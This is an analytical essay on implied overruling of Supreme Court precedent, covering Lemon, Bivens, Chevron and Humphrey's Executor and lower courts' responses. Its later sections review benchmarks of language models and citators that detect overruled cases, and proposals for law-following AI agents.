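The Establishment Clause of the First Amendment bars laws "respecting an establishment of religion". In *Lemon*, the Court used it to strike down two state programmes that gave money to private schools, including religious ones. Chief Justice Burger told judges to ask whether a government action had a secular purpose, whether its effect was to favour religion, and whether it entangled government too closely with religion. Justice O'Connor later proposed that judges assess purpose and effect by whether a reasonable observer would think the government was endorsing a religion and treating everyone else as outsiders. The Court has treated this endorsement test as a branch of *Lemon*.

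Critics complained almost from the start that *Lemon* had no principled basis and produced unpredictable results. *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* (Bradley and Grove, 2025) traces how the Court treated *Lemon* over the following decades.

| Year | Decision | What the Court did |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | *Marsh v. Chambers* | Upheld prayers before legislative sessions by looking at history, without applying *Lemon* |
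| 1992 | *Lee v. Weisman* | Refused to reconsider *Lemon*, then struck down a graduation prayer using a test of coercion |
| 1993 | *Lamb's Chapel* | Applied *Lemon* and let a religious group use school property |
| 2000 | *Santa Fe v. Doe* | Applied *Lemon* and struck down a policy of student-led prayer at school football games |
| 2005 | *McCreary County v. ACLU* | Applied *Lemon* and struck down courthouse displays of the Ten Commandments |
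| 2005 | *Van Orden v. Perry* | Upheld a Ten Commandments display at a state capitol; the main opinion, which lacked a majority, did not rely on *Lemon* |
| 2019 | *American Legion* | Upheld a cross on public land; no majority opinion rejected *Lemon* |

Anyone predicting *Lemon*'s future from this record would probably have been wrong at least once. After *Marsh*, some observers expected the Court to replace the test, but the Court soon returned to it. After *Lee*, Justice Scalia welcomed the "interment" of *Lemon*, and the law professor Michael Paulsen published the article "Lemon Is Dead". The Court applied the test again the next year, in *Lamb's Chapel*. Scalia compared it to a ghoul in a horror film that keeps sitting up in its grave, and he counted five sitting justices who had rejected it in their own opinions and a sixth who had joined such an opinion. Justice White replied for the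 majority that there is "a proper way to inter an established decision" and that the Court had not overruled *Lemon*.

*American Legion* came closest to ending the *Lemon* test. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, described the test's shortcomings and preferred to judge longstanding monuments by history. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch rejected *Lemon* in separate opinions. Justice Kagan provided the fifth vote for other parts of Alito's opinion but did not join the passages against *Lemon*, because she thought its focus on purposes and effects was still crucial. Six justices had now rejected the test, at least for monuments, but no single opinion rejecting it had five votes.

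### Kennedy v. Bremerton

Kennedy, a football coach at a public high school in Washington State, regularly prayed on the fifty-yard line, sometimes with his players. The school district worried that this violated the Establishment Clause, so it asked him to stop praying in public while on duty and offered him a private place to pray. He sued and lost in the trial court in 2020 and in the Ninth Circuit in 2021. The Ninth Circuit used the endorsement test and relied particularly on *Santa Fe*, in which the Supreme Court had applied that test to prayer at high school football games.

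Several Ninth Circuit judges wanted to rehear the case. Judge Nelson wrote that *American Legion* had "effectively killed" *Lemon*, though he conceded that the Supreme Court had not formally overruled it.

The Supreme Court reversed in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022). Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the Ninth Circuit had erred by relying on *Lemon*, because the test's shortcomings had become so apparent that the Court "long ago abandoned Lemon and its endorsement test offshoot". He did not explain when or in which decision the Court had abandoned it.

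Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Breyer and Kagan, dissented. She pointed out that the majority relied chiefly on Alito's opinion in *American Legion*, and that only Thomas, Gorsuch and Justice Kavanaugh, each writing separately, had categorically rejected *Lemon* in that case. In her view, the Court was itself "overruling Lemon entirely and in all contexts" in *Kennedy*.

The dissent gives the more convincing account of the timing. In *McCreary County* a majority refused to abandon *Lemon*'s requirement of a secular purpose, and the Court then said little about the test for almost fifteen years. The earliest the Court could plausibly have abandoned the test is therefore in *American Legion*, only two years before the Ninth Circuit ruled, which is hard to describe as "long ago". When the Court remarked in *Groff v. DeJoy* in 2023 that *Lemon* was "now abrogated", it cited *Kennedy* and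 no earlier decision.

Gorsuch's version is also difficult to reconcile with the direct-application rule. In *Kennedy* the Court faulted a lower court for not treating a precedent as implicitly overruled, which it had declined in *Agostini* to say lower courts should do. One could defend the majority by arguing that *Lemon* no longer controlled every Establishment Clause case, since the Court had decided cases on legislative prayer and public monuments without it. That would have been a good reason not to apply *Lemon* to an old war memorial, but the Court had applied the test to school prayer in *Santa Fe*, and no later majority had withdrawn that decision.

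The Court could have ruled for the coach without criticising the Ninth Circuit. In *Agostini* it had overruled *Aguilar* while holding that the trial judge had been right to keep following it, and Gorsuch could have done the same with *Lemon* in a sentence. Instead, he gave judges reason to think that following a Supreme Court precedent can be an error, just as departing from one can. The Court was more forgiving two years later, when it overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* and said that lower courts, "bound by even our crumbling precedents", had understandably continued to apply it.

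### What the appeals courts had been doing

If the Supreme Court had abandoned *Lemon* long before 2022, one might expect the appeals courts to have noticed. To find out, Bradley and Grove searched the Westlaw database for appeals decisions with "establishment clause" in the summary and "Lemon" in the text. The search returned 366 cases, and they coded every fifth one from 1971 to 2023, about 73 in all. They recorded whether the court had applied the test and the party of the president who had nominated each judge.

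Appeals courts applied *Lemon* steadily from the 1970s until *Kennedy*, with no substantial difference between judges nominated by presidents of different parties. Bradley and Grove conclude that the lower courts had treated the test as good law, which they say significantly undermines the majority's claim in *Kennedy*. They cite two earlier empirical studies that reached a similar conclusion.

The sample supports this general finding better than it supports finer ones. It contains fewer than two decisions a year, so it can show little about the three years between *American Legion* and *Kennedy*, and it could easily miss a modest difference between Democratic and Republican nominees. The search also left out church-state decisions that did not name *Lemon*. These were probably rare while the test was standard, but the panels that issued them are the ones most likely to have considered the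 test abandoned.

Some lower-court judges disliked the test but followed it anyway. In 1992 a Sixth Circuit panel joined others in expressing "confusion and frustration" with *Lemon*. In a 2009 case about a Ten Commandments display, the Tenth Circuit wrote, "While the Supreme Court may be free to ignore Lemon, this court is not."

After *American Legion*, the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits added the four votes in Alito's plurality to those of Thomas and Gorsuch and concluded that *Lemon* no longer governed religious displays. "Lemon is dead. Well, sort of," the Eleventh Circuit wrote in 2020 in a case about a 34-foot cross in Pensacola. The same circuit kept its own precedents in *Townsend* and *Dubois* because no later Supreme Court decision was clearly on point, so it was arguably more willing to set aside the Supreme Court's precedent than its own. But the Supreme Court had just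 upheld a cross on public land, and the circuit limited its conclusion to displays and monuments.

Judge Hamilton of the Seventh Circuit objected to this counting of votes in 2021, writing that the Supreme Court had not gone nearly that far and that *Lemon* had survived decades of predictions of its demise. Scalia had published much the same count in 1993, and the appeals courts kept applying the test.

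### Bivens and Chevron

Bradley and Grove repeated the exercise with two other precedents that the Court had weakened over time. One was *Bivens*, the basis for damages suits against federal officers. They found 1,610 appeals decisions and coded every tenth one up to 2014 and every fifth one from 2015 to 2023.

Until the mid-1990s the appeals courts heard fewer *Bivens* cases and allowed a larger share of the claims, including some very different from those the Supreme Court had approved. In 1991, for example, the Eighth Circuit let a former Agriculture Department employee sue under the First Amendment over his dismissal. Over the next twenty years the Supreme Court rejected every *Bivens* claim it considered but did not rewrite the test. Appeals rose sharply and the success rate fell. Many panels avoided deciding whether *Bivens* applied by dismissing the suit for another reason, such as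 a missed deadline.

Then, in *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017), a majority of the Court revised the test and called the expansion of *Bivens* "disfavored". Litigation and successful claims both dropped, and panels that rejected claims generally did so under the new test. For example, Charles Mack, a federal prisoner, said that prison officers had got him fired from the commissary because he complained of mistreatment. The Third Circuit allowed his First Amendment claim in 2011 and again in 2016, relying on its own precedent the second time. In 2020 it rejected the same claim because of *Abbasi*.

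*Jacobs* and *Loumiet* showed that *Abbasi* left some questions open. The circuits also disagree about how closely a new case must resemble *Bivens*.

In 2021 the Fifth Circuit rejected Kevin Byrd's lawsuit against Ray Lamb, a Homeland Security agent who he said had threatened to shoot him in a car park. The panel distinguished *Bivens* because Lamb had not searched Byrd's home, handcuffed him in front of his family or strip-searched him. Judge Willett agreed that precedent required this result, but he called *Bivens* "technically on the books but practically a dead letter". In 2023 the Seventh Circuit let a man sue a drug agent for allegedly punching him in the face in a hotel lobby. It considered the differences between a hotel and a home trivial.

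For *Chevron*, Bradley and Grove coded every fifth of 288 appeals decisions from 2013 to 2023. The Supreme Court last deferred to an agency under *Chevron* in 2016, and commentators were already calling the doctrine moribund, but the appeals courts kept using it. In 2018 a Third Circuit panel wrote that the doctrine was "open to question, but it is the law". Use of the doctrine did not fall noticeably until about 2021, perhaps because the government was invoking it less often. Some judges were also growing resistant. In 2023 the en banc Fifth Circuit gave three reasons why *Chevron* would not apply to a federal rule on machine guns, although the government had not relied on the doctrine.

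The three histories suggest that appeals courts respond much more to a majority opinion that changes a test than to years of silence or complaints from individual justices.

### Which signals should count

Bradley and Grove say that a precedent is in disfavour when the Court suggests it deserves less weight than it first seemed to deserve. They identify five signs of this and would let lower courts rely on two of them.

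| Sign of disfavour | Example | May a lower court rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Justices disparage the precedent | Scalia on *Lemon* | Only if the criticism is in a binding decision |
| The Court distinguishes or narrows it | *Abbasi* on *Bivens* | Yes, if the decision is binding |
| The Court fails to cite it where it seems to apply | *Chevron* after 2016 | No |
| The Court decides cases in related areas that seem inconsistent with it | Modern limits on where companies can be sued, against a 1917 rule allowing suits by consent | No |
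| The Court gives up the method behind it | The refusal to read private rights to sue into statutes, against *Bivens* | No |

Bradley and Grove think lower courts should not discount a precedent because of concurring opinions, mainly because the Court makes law by majority. Otherwise, a few justices could change federal law without persuading a majority. Justices do sometimes use concurrences to advise lower courts. In 2023 Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Justice Barrett, advised them to set aside the idea, from *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that states get special treatment when courts decide whether they can sue. Bradley and Grove think lower courts should disregard such advice.

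Bradley and Grove exclude silence, related cases and changes of method because these are unreliable evidence of what the Court will do with the precedent. For example, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court found the 1917 rule on consent in tension with later cases on personal jurisdiction (the limits on where a court can make a defendant answer a suit), but the U.S. Supreme Court kept the rule in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023). Bradley and Grove also exclude justices' questions at oral argument and the Court's emergency orders, which are provisional.

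This model fits the direct-application rule better than it may seem to. The rule tells lower courts to follow a directly controlling precedent even if the Court has rejected the precedent's reasons "in some other line of decisions", and two of the signs that the model excludes are ways of rejecting those reasons. The rule also applies only to precedents that directly control the case. When the Court narrows a precedent, as it did in *Abbasi*, the precedent directly controls fewer cases, and a judge who accepts the narrowing is following the Court.

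The harder cases involve criticism in a majority opinion. In *Abbasi*, Justice Kennedy wrote that the Court might decide *Bivens* differently today, but that he did not mean to cast doubt on it for searches and seizures. A judge who gives weight to the first remark will read *Bivens* more narrowly than one who gives weight to the second, and the model has no rule for balancing the two. Under the model, though, the Ninth Circuit was clearly right to apply *Lemon*, because by 2021 no binding decision had criticised the test or withdrawn it from school prayer.

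### The case against the direct-application rule

The parties suffer from the inconsistency that Bryant and Breedon object to, as investors did between *McMahon* and the overruling of *Wilko*. A litigant who wants an outdated precedent overruled must lose in the lower courts and then persuade the Supreme Court to take the case, which it rarely does.

Shannon's *Overruled by Implication* argues that a court can only follow, distinguish or overrule a relevant precedent. If so, the Supreme Court overrules an old precedent when it decides a case in a way that it cannot reconcile with that precedent, and a lower court that keeps applying the precedent is applying something that is no longer law.

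One answer is that the rule allocates authority. The Court's decisions can conflict, but only the Court may say which of them survives. The history of *Lemon* supplies a practical answer. By Shannon's reasoning, a lower court could have concluded in 1992 that *Lee* had overruled *Lemon*, and the Supreme Court would have contradicted it the following year. Similarly, the Court's recent decisions gave observers good reason to expect it to abandon a 1980 precedent on suits to enforce federal statutes, but in 2023 eight justices kept it.

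Lower courts guessed more often before 1989. Bradley and Grove cite a 1982 article by Margaret Kniffin on "anticipatory overruling", in which a lower court drops a precedent because it expects the Supreme Court to do so, and a 1990 article by C. Steven Bradford whose title calls the Court's rejection of the practice "ill-advised". They think guessing is risky and also unhelpful to the Court, because the justices benefit more from a lower judge's own view of the law than from a prediction of theirs. The rule still allows lower judges to give their own views. The Sixth Circuit criticised *Lemon* while applying it, and Gorsuch attacked *Chevron* in a 2016 concurrence as an appeals judge.

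These replies are stronger against letting judges predict what a higher court will do than against a rule like *Miller v. Gammie*, under which a judge asks what that court has already done. The best reason for treating Supreme Court precedents more strictly than circuit precedents is probably that mistakes about them are harder to correct. The en banc court can restore a circuit precedent that a Ninth Circuit panel wrongly drops, but if panels in several circuits wrongly drop a Supreme Court precedent, only the Supreme Court can restore it everywhere, and it may not take a suitable case for years.

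The rule still causes problems when the Court weakens a precedent and leaves it in place. In 2007, the Court narrowed an old decision on taxpayers' right to sue. Scalia wanted to overrule the decision, and he complained that the Court was returning it to the lower courts "weakened, denigrated, more incomprehensible than ever, and yet somehow technically alive". Bradley and Grove argue that the Court may properly weaken a precedent without overruling it, but only through binding decisions, and that a lower court that is unsure whether a precedent survives should presume that it does.

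### Humphrey's Executor

Judges had to apply the rule under unusual pressure in 2025, when President Trump began firing the heads of independent agencies. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court had unanimously ruled against President Roosevelt after he fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court had held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that a president may remove executive officials at will, but in *Humphrey's Executor* it distinguished that case, reasoning that the FTC assisted Congress and the courts and used no executive power.

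Later decisions left little of that reasoning intact. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend *Humphrey's Executor* to new kinds of agency, but it did not overrule the decision.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He had also fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that a trial judge reinstated Wilcox, and that the en banc D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that ruling because the Supreme Court had repeatedly said *Humphrey's Executor* was still a precedent. The Supreme Court then suspended the ruling,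 explaining that the government would probably show that the board exercised considerable executive power.

Another trial judge soon ordered Slaughter's reinstatement. In September a divided D.C. Circuit panel again refused to intervene, because there was "controlling and directly on point Supreme Court precedent". The Supreme Court's order about Wilcox concerned a different agency, whereas Humphrey had sat on the FTC. The Supreme Court suspended Slaughter's reinstatement too and took the case before the D.C. Circuit could decide the appeal. According to 6abc's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*, the Court gave no explanation, and the three dissenting justices cited *Humphrey's Executor*.

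The two courts could disagree about suspending the ruling without either misunderstanding the law. A court deciding whether to suspend a ruling considers, among other things, whether the appeal is likely to succeed. The D.C. Circuit had to assume that *Humphrey's Executor* would still bind the judges who heard the appeal, but the justices did not, because they could overrule it. Slaughter therefore won under the law that bound the lower courts but stayed out of office while the case went on.

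One could argue that *Humphrey's Executor* did not directly control her case because the FTC had changed. By 2025 the agency enforced some 80 statutes, issued binding rules and collected billions of dollars in civil penalties. But the D.C. Circuit panel pointed out that the Supreme Court had known about these powers for decades and had left the precedent in place. Bradley and Grove's model probably supports the panel. The 2010 and 2020 decisions gave lower courts a good reason to refuse to extend *Humphrey's Executor* to other agencies, but not a good reason to stop applying it to the FTC.

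The Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court had "long ago abandoned" the idea that some powers are only partly executive, which resembles Gorsuch's phrase in *Kennedy*. Gorsuch had not included an explicit overruling, but Roberts added one: "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it." He also reported, without criticism, that the trial judge had considered herself bound by *Humphrey's*.

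Roberts cited the lower courts' confusion over *Humphrey's Executor* as a reason to overrule it. Some judges had read it to protect all multimember agencies, others to protect only those balanced between the parties, and one to protect only those materially indistinguishable from the FTC of 1935. Roberts concluded that nobody knew how to apply it. The Court had caused much of this confusion by narrowing the precedent for decades without saying how much remained.

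*Slaughter* may have undermined two other precedents, decided almost a century apart, that let Congress restrict the removal of some "inferior officers", who work under the heads of agencies. The Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it did not explicitly address inferior officers. A trial judge who hears an inferior officer's case will have to follow the two precedents if they directly apply, even if she expects the Supreme Court to overrule them.

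## Whether language models can tell that a precedent has been overruled

A law-following AI agent would have to notice that a precedent had lost its force before it could decide how to respond. Researchers have tested whether the language models behind such agents can recognise an overruling that a court announces, but they have hardly tested implied overruling. There is also little published evidence of how well the commercial services that flag overruled cases for lawyers detect implied overruling.

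### Overrulings that the Supreme Court announced

The most direct test is Zhang, Savelka and Ashley's *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (October 2025). It tested five models on 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases from the Constitution Annotated, an official reference work. Each pair consists of a decision and the earlier case or cases it overruled. The models received the full text of the overruling decision, including any concurrences and dissents, with a median length of 17,607 words.

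The models had three tasks for each pair of cases. In the first, they had to name what the later decision had overruled. In the second, they had to say whether it had overruled the older case, answering true, false or unknown, and the right answer was always "true". The third task swapped the two cases, so the right answer was always "false", because a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 95% confidence intervals.

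| Model (2025) | Names the overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the swapped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 ± 5.8 | 75.4 ± 5.5 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 ± 5.7 | 42.4 ± 6.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 ± 6.0 | 6.4 ± 3.1 | 62.7 ± 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.9 ± 1.0 | 11.9 ± 4.1 | 92.0 ± 3.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1 ± 1.8 | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 97.5 ± 2.0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of error in the naming task. Sometimes a model named only some of the overruled cases. For example, one response listed only one of the two decisions that the Court overruled in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Sometimes a model named a case that the Court had only mentioned. And sometimes it invented an answer. Asked about *Garland v. Washington* (1914), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, a 1925 case that appears nowhere in the opinion.

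GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally good at naming the overruled case, but they made different errors when asked to confirm the overruling. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times and "false" only 5 times. GPT-5 answered "unknown" 3 times and "false" 55 times, so in almost a quarter of the pairs it denied an overruling that the Court had announced in the text it was given. Oddly, Gemini often named the right case unprompted but then did not confirm the same overruling. The wording of the question, or the option of answering "unknown", probably affected the scores as much as the model's reading of the opinion.

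GPT-5 also did much better on modern cases. It named the overruled case in 82% of the pairs from 1954 onwards but in only 35% of those from before 1882, although the older group has just 17 pairs. All of these scores are from 2025. OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations of models, and nobody seems to have published their results on this test.

### What the 236 pairs leave out

All 236 pairs are express overrulings. The source list includes a case only if a majority of the Court said it was overruling that case, and excludes cases that the Court merely distinguished, limited or discredited. By that standard *Rodriguez de Quijas* counts as overruling *Wilko*, but *McMahon* does not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call express overruling a straightforward scenario. Models would probably do worse on implied overrulings, but the results don't measure how much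 worse. A model could also get better at finding an announcement in a long opinion without getting better at comparing the reasoning of two opinions.

The test also measures only how often a model misses an overruling, not how often it reports one that has not happened, and courts can make both mistakes. No pair consists of an older case and a later decision that criticised it but left it in force. A model reading *American Legion*, for example, would have needed to see that the Court had not overruled *Lemon*, even though justices had criticised it. The only false statements in the test are the swapped ones, which a model can reject by looking at the dates. A model that answered "true" whenever the dates allowed it would have scored 100% on both questions.

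An older test, from the 2023 LegalBench collection of legal tasks for language models, is easier still. The model classifies a single sentence from an opinion by whether it overrules earlier law. Attorneys picked the overruling sentences by hand, and the rest are random. Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, reproduces an overruling sentence in which a court disapproves the decisions of another district, and a random one in which police find a syringe hidden in a purse.

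Belew trained four small models on 2,000 of these sentences and tested them on 400 more. All four scored above 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines how many overrulings a model finds with how many of its findings are correct. One had previously been trained on Wikipedia and no legal texts, yet it scored 0.962. Vocabulary seems to be enough for most of the task, but it can also mislead. One of the legal models predicted with 99% confidence that a court had overruled something when the court had followed its precedent, rejecting a constitutional challenge for the same reasons as in an earlier case.

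Success on this task is almost no evidence that a model can detect implied overruling, where no sentence states that the precedent has been overruled. For example, neither *Antoine* nor *Kalina* states that *Babcock* is overruled.

### Services that flag overruled cases

Lawyers use citators to check whether a case is still good law. These services list the later decisions that cite a case and flag those that overrule, criticise or distinguish it. The main American ones are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, which employ legal editors to classify the citations.

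The law librarian Paul Hellyer compared Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite in 2018. He collected 357 later citations to 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit published in January 1984, choosing citations that at least one service had marked as negative. As LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) recounts, all three services agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of them. By Hellyer's reading, Shepard's and KeyCite had missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative citations, and BCite more than two-thirds. The sample included four cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. Every service misdescribed at least one of them, and one service misdescribed three.

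Hellyer's figures are eight years old, and at least one company has since added a tool aimed at implied overruling. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and its citator KeyCite, describes the tool in an undated product page, *Quickly uncover implied overrulings with KeyCite Overruling Risk*. The company says that ordinary citators depend on a direct citation between two cases. Its tool looks for points of law that rest on a decision a court has since overruled or otherwise invalidated, and highlights the affected paragraphs. The company gives no accuracy figure.

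The tool, as described, covers only part of what the judges in *Miller v. Gammie* were arguing about, because it needs an invalid decision to start from. The conflict in *Miller* came from a change in the Supreme Court's approach to immunity, and it is not obvious that any case supporting *Babcock* had become invalid. The tool might also flag decisions that are still binding. A decision that rests on *Chevron* can still be binding after *Loper Bright*, and *Staten* remained law in the Ninth Circuit long after the Third Circuit had abandoned the decision that inspired it.

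Filevine sells a rival citator, so it has an interest in finding fault with these services. In its *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), its chief executive claims that the older citators handle implicit overrulings poorly, but he offers no data on that point.

### Tests published in 2026

In *Validate Your Authority* (2026), Demir and Canbaz tested whether language models could do what citators do, which is classify how a later court treated an older case. They used Hellyer's data, removed the citations on which he thought reasonable experts might differ, and kept the 239 for which they could find the later opinion. The paper appeared in May 2026, but the models they tested date from 2025.

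Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 79.1%, when the models chose among five broad categories, but a model that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have been right about 65% of the time. Gemini recognised 21 of the 30 cases that a court had overruled or otherwise invalidated. With 16 finer labels, GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 67.7%. Demir and Canbaz describe the input inconsistently, as both the relevant paragraphs and the full opinion, so it is hard to say how difficult the task was.

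Only one of the 239 items carries the label "implied overruling recognized by". GPT-5-mini identified it, but also wrongly applied the label to about four other citations. One example is too few to measure accuracy. The label also means that a later court has recognised the implied overruling, so even in this item a judge had already detected it.

*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, January 2026) tested GPT-4o, by then an old model, on 500 plainly worded claims about Supreme Court law. The model had to decide whether each claim was supported, refuted or based on an overruled case. It was right 60.0% of the time, or 57.4% when it could search the web. Answering "supported" every time would have scored 56%.

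The "overruled" label in *CaseFacts* is also not fully reliable. Putta and colleagues defined it as explicit overruling, but they found candidates by having a language model look for contradictions between case summaries. They then checked that the Court had disposed of the later case with a word such as "reversed". But "reversed" refers to the lower court's judgment, so the older precedent may have survived. Human reviewers discarded 15 of the 59 overruled claims they examined, a much higher share than for the other labels.

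Two smaller tests from August 2026 suggest that newer models may still have trouble with law that has changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 contract law questions. On two groups of questions about settled doctrine, the systems were right at least 80% of the time. On ten questions about a 2018 Indian statute and the cases that followed it, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The researchers suspect that older case law influences the answers too much, but say they cannot show this, and ten questions is a very small sample. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which also used small samples of 17 to 37 citations each, found that models had particular difficulty assessing citations to cases that a later court had distinguished or criticised, as has happened to many undermined precedents.

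The newest evidence, from October 2026, concerns a related weakness, choosing an answer when none of the options is right. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages from court opinions with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and asked them to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Models that generate text still chose a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of them) of those passages.

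Demir also tested systems that return a probability for each option. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the passages that had no right one, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the passages that included it. Every text-generating model rejected the correct holding less than 8% of the time. Choosing between a strict and a loose legal test involves the same kind of trade-off. Demir used mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. No passage required a model to decide whether a case was still good law.

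*Thomson* (2026), an August paper on a language model of that name, describes a task closer to what an agent would face. In each of its 401 scenarios, a user tells the model to summarise an overruled case and draft a paragraph relying on it. The model passes if it recognises the overruling and either refuses or explains why the case is unusable. Unlike multiple-choice questions, this task tests whether a model acts on what it knows.

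*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool whose designers considered letting it search all case law, but thought this too unreliable without information about which cases were still good law. The paper calls the automatic detection of overturned cases an unresolved research problem. The designers instead had the tool search earlier briefs and office guidance, which include alerts about overturned cases.

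### When the experts disagree

A French study is closer to implied overruling in one respect, because the court does not name the relevant law. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a passage from a trial court's decision applies a given article of the French Civil Code without citing it. Two legally trained annotators judged all 1,015 pairs of passage and article and disagreed on 339 (33%). A third annotator settled the disputes.

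The best result came from combining four models, which together reached an F1 score of 0.70. This combination wrongly reported an implicit citation 66 times, and 45 of those errors were on pairs that the experts had disputed. Disputed pairs also made up more than half of all the pairs that the experts finally rejected, so the error rate was 14.3% on disputed rejections and 8.4% on the others. For implicit citations that the models missed, there were too few disputed cases to show a reliable difference. The models were not noticeably less confident where the experts disagreed, so their confidence was a poor guide in those cases.

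The pairs were unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that OpenAI's o3 model had accepted as implicit citations, and the experts rejected 565 of them. The models they tested had at most 70 billion parameters and were much weaker than the strongest available. Identifying the rule a court applied is also simpler than deciding whether two courts' reasoning is compatible. The study therefore gives no estimate of how well a model would detect implied overruling.

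Disputed cases make it hard to build a test of whether language models can recognize implicit overruling. If researchers remove these cases, as Demir and Canbaz did, they lose precedents like *Vongxay*, over which the Ninth Circuit's judges divided. If they keep them, they need some way to decide which answer is correct, and they could use later rulings to do so. According to TechBuzz News (2026), Filevine collected cases in which a later court had explicitly found that one earlier opinion overruled another, and checked whether Westlaw and LexisNexis had caught it. Those were small internal studies by a competitor, but independent researchers could use the same method.

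A test of this ability would have to use recent rulings, because a model trained on *Miller* can report that *Babcock* is no longer law without comparing any reasoning. It would also need cases in which a court found no overruling, and those findings can change. A model that classified the Ninth Circuit's plain-error exception as overruled would have been wrong according to the *Gomez* panel and largely right according to the en banc court.

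The correct answer also depends on the court, as the circuits' disagreement over felons' gun rights after *Bruen* shows. To be complete, a question would therefore have to give the model the old and new opinions, the name of the court, and the test that its panels apply.

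## When an AI agent might stop following an older official reading

A model that could reliably detect an implied overruling would still need a rule for how to respond. Courts designed their tests of implied overruling for judges, who hear from both sides and whose decisions a higher court can usually review. An AI agent often hears only from a user who wants something done. The main proposals for law-following AI discuss whose reading of the law an agent should use, but they leave much of that question open.

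### Whose reading counts

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when told to take them. They have in mind future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert, and they think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power. They prefer the law to a company's own list of values partly because people broadly agree on where the law comes from and because courts can settle disputes about what it means. But an agent benefits from court rulings only if it can tell which ones are still in force.

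They consider two ways for an agent to decide whether an action is legal. It could reach its own conclusion from the statutes and cases, but they worry that this would sometimes produce "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and that agents ready to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. Or it could predict what a court would decide, which they find more appealing because courts have the authority to say what the law is. Prediction helps little where no court is likely to rule, and many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a court.

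An agent predicting how courts would rule should not conclude that an act is legal on the grounds that it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or persuade the president to grant a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the agent's prediction to an *Erie* guess, in which a federal judge applying state law that the state's own courts have left unclear predicts how the state's highest court would rule. The judge may not base that prediction on the fact that one of the state court's justices takes bribes.

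When later decisions have undermined a precedent, the agent must also know which court to predict. After *McMahon*, an agent that predicted the Supreme Court would have stopped following *Wilko* too soon, as the Fifth Circuit did. So the agent should probably predict what a court would decide today if it followed its own rules about precedent. Those rules, which vary by circuit and include tests such as the one in *Miller v. Gammie*, then become part of the law the agent follows.

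*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys efforts to build legal rules and methods into AI systems. It treats the method of interpretation as a choice designers must make, for example between following a statute's words and following its purpose. Designers must also choose whose law applies, since an agent's servers, developer and user may all be in different places. The choice of jurisdiction can decide the answer, as it could by the end of 2024, when a felon in Philadelphia and a felon in Atlanta were subject to opposite rulings on whether gun-rights decisions from before *Bruen* still counted.

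Kolt and colleagues see it as a strength of law that legislatures and courts keep changing it, so that the target an agent aims at updates "automatically". They add that the agent still has to take in the changes, perhaps from up-to-date legal databases. A database can record that a court has expressly overruled a case, but it can't record an implied overruling until someone judges that one has happened, and the agent may have to be the first to make that judgement.

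Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI models already resemble judges because both extend patterns from past decisions to new situations. When precedent supports several answers equally well, a judge chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle, and Caputo thinks models face the same kind of choice. The comparison is useful for gaps in the law, but less so for an undermined precedent, where the law already has an answer and the question is who may discard it.

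Authorities can also conflict outside the courts. The president can interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following requirement would intrude on that power if it made government AI agents refuse to follow the president's interpretation, and they leave the question for later research.

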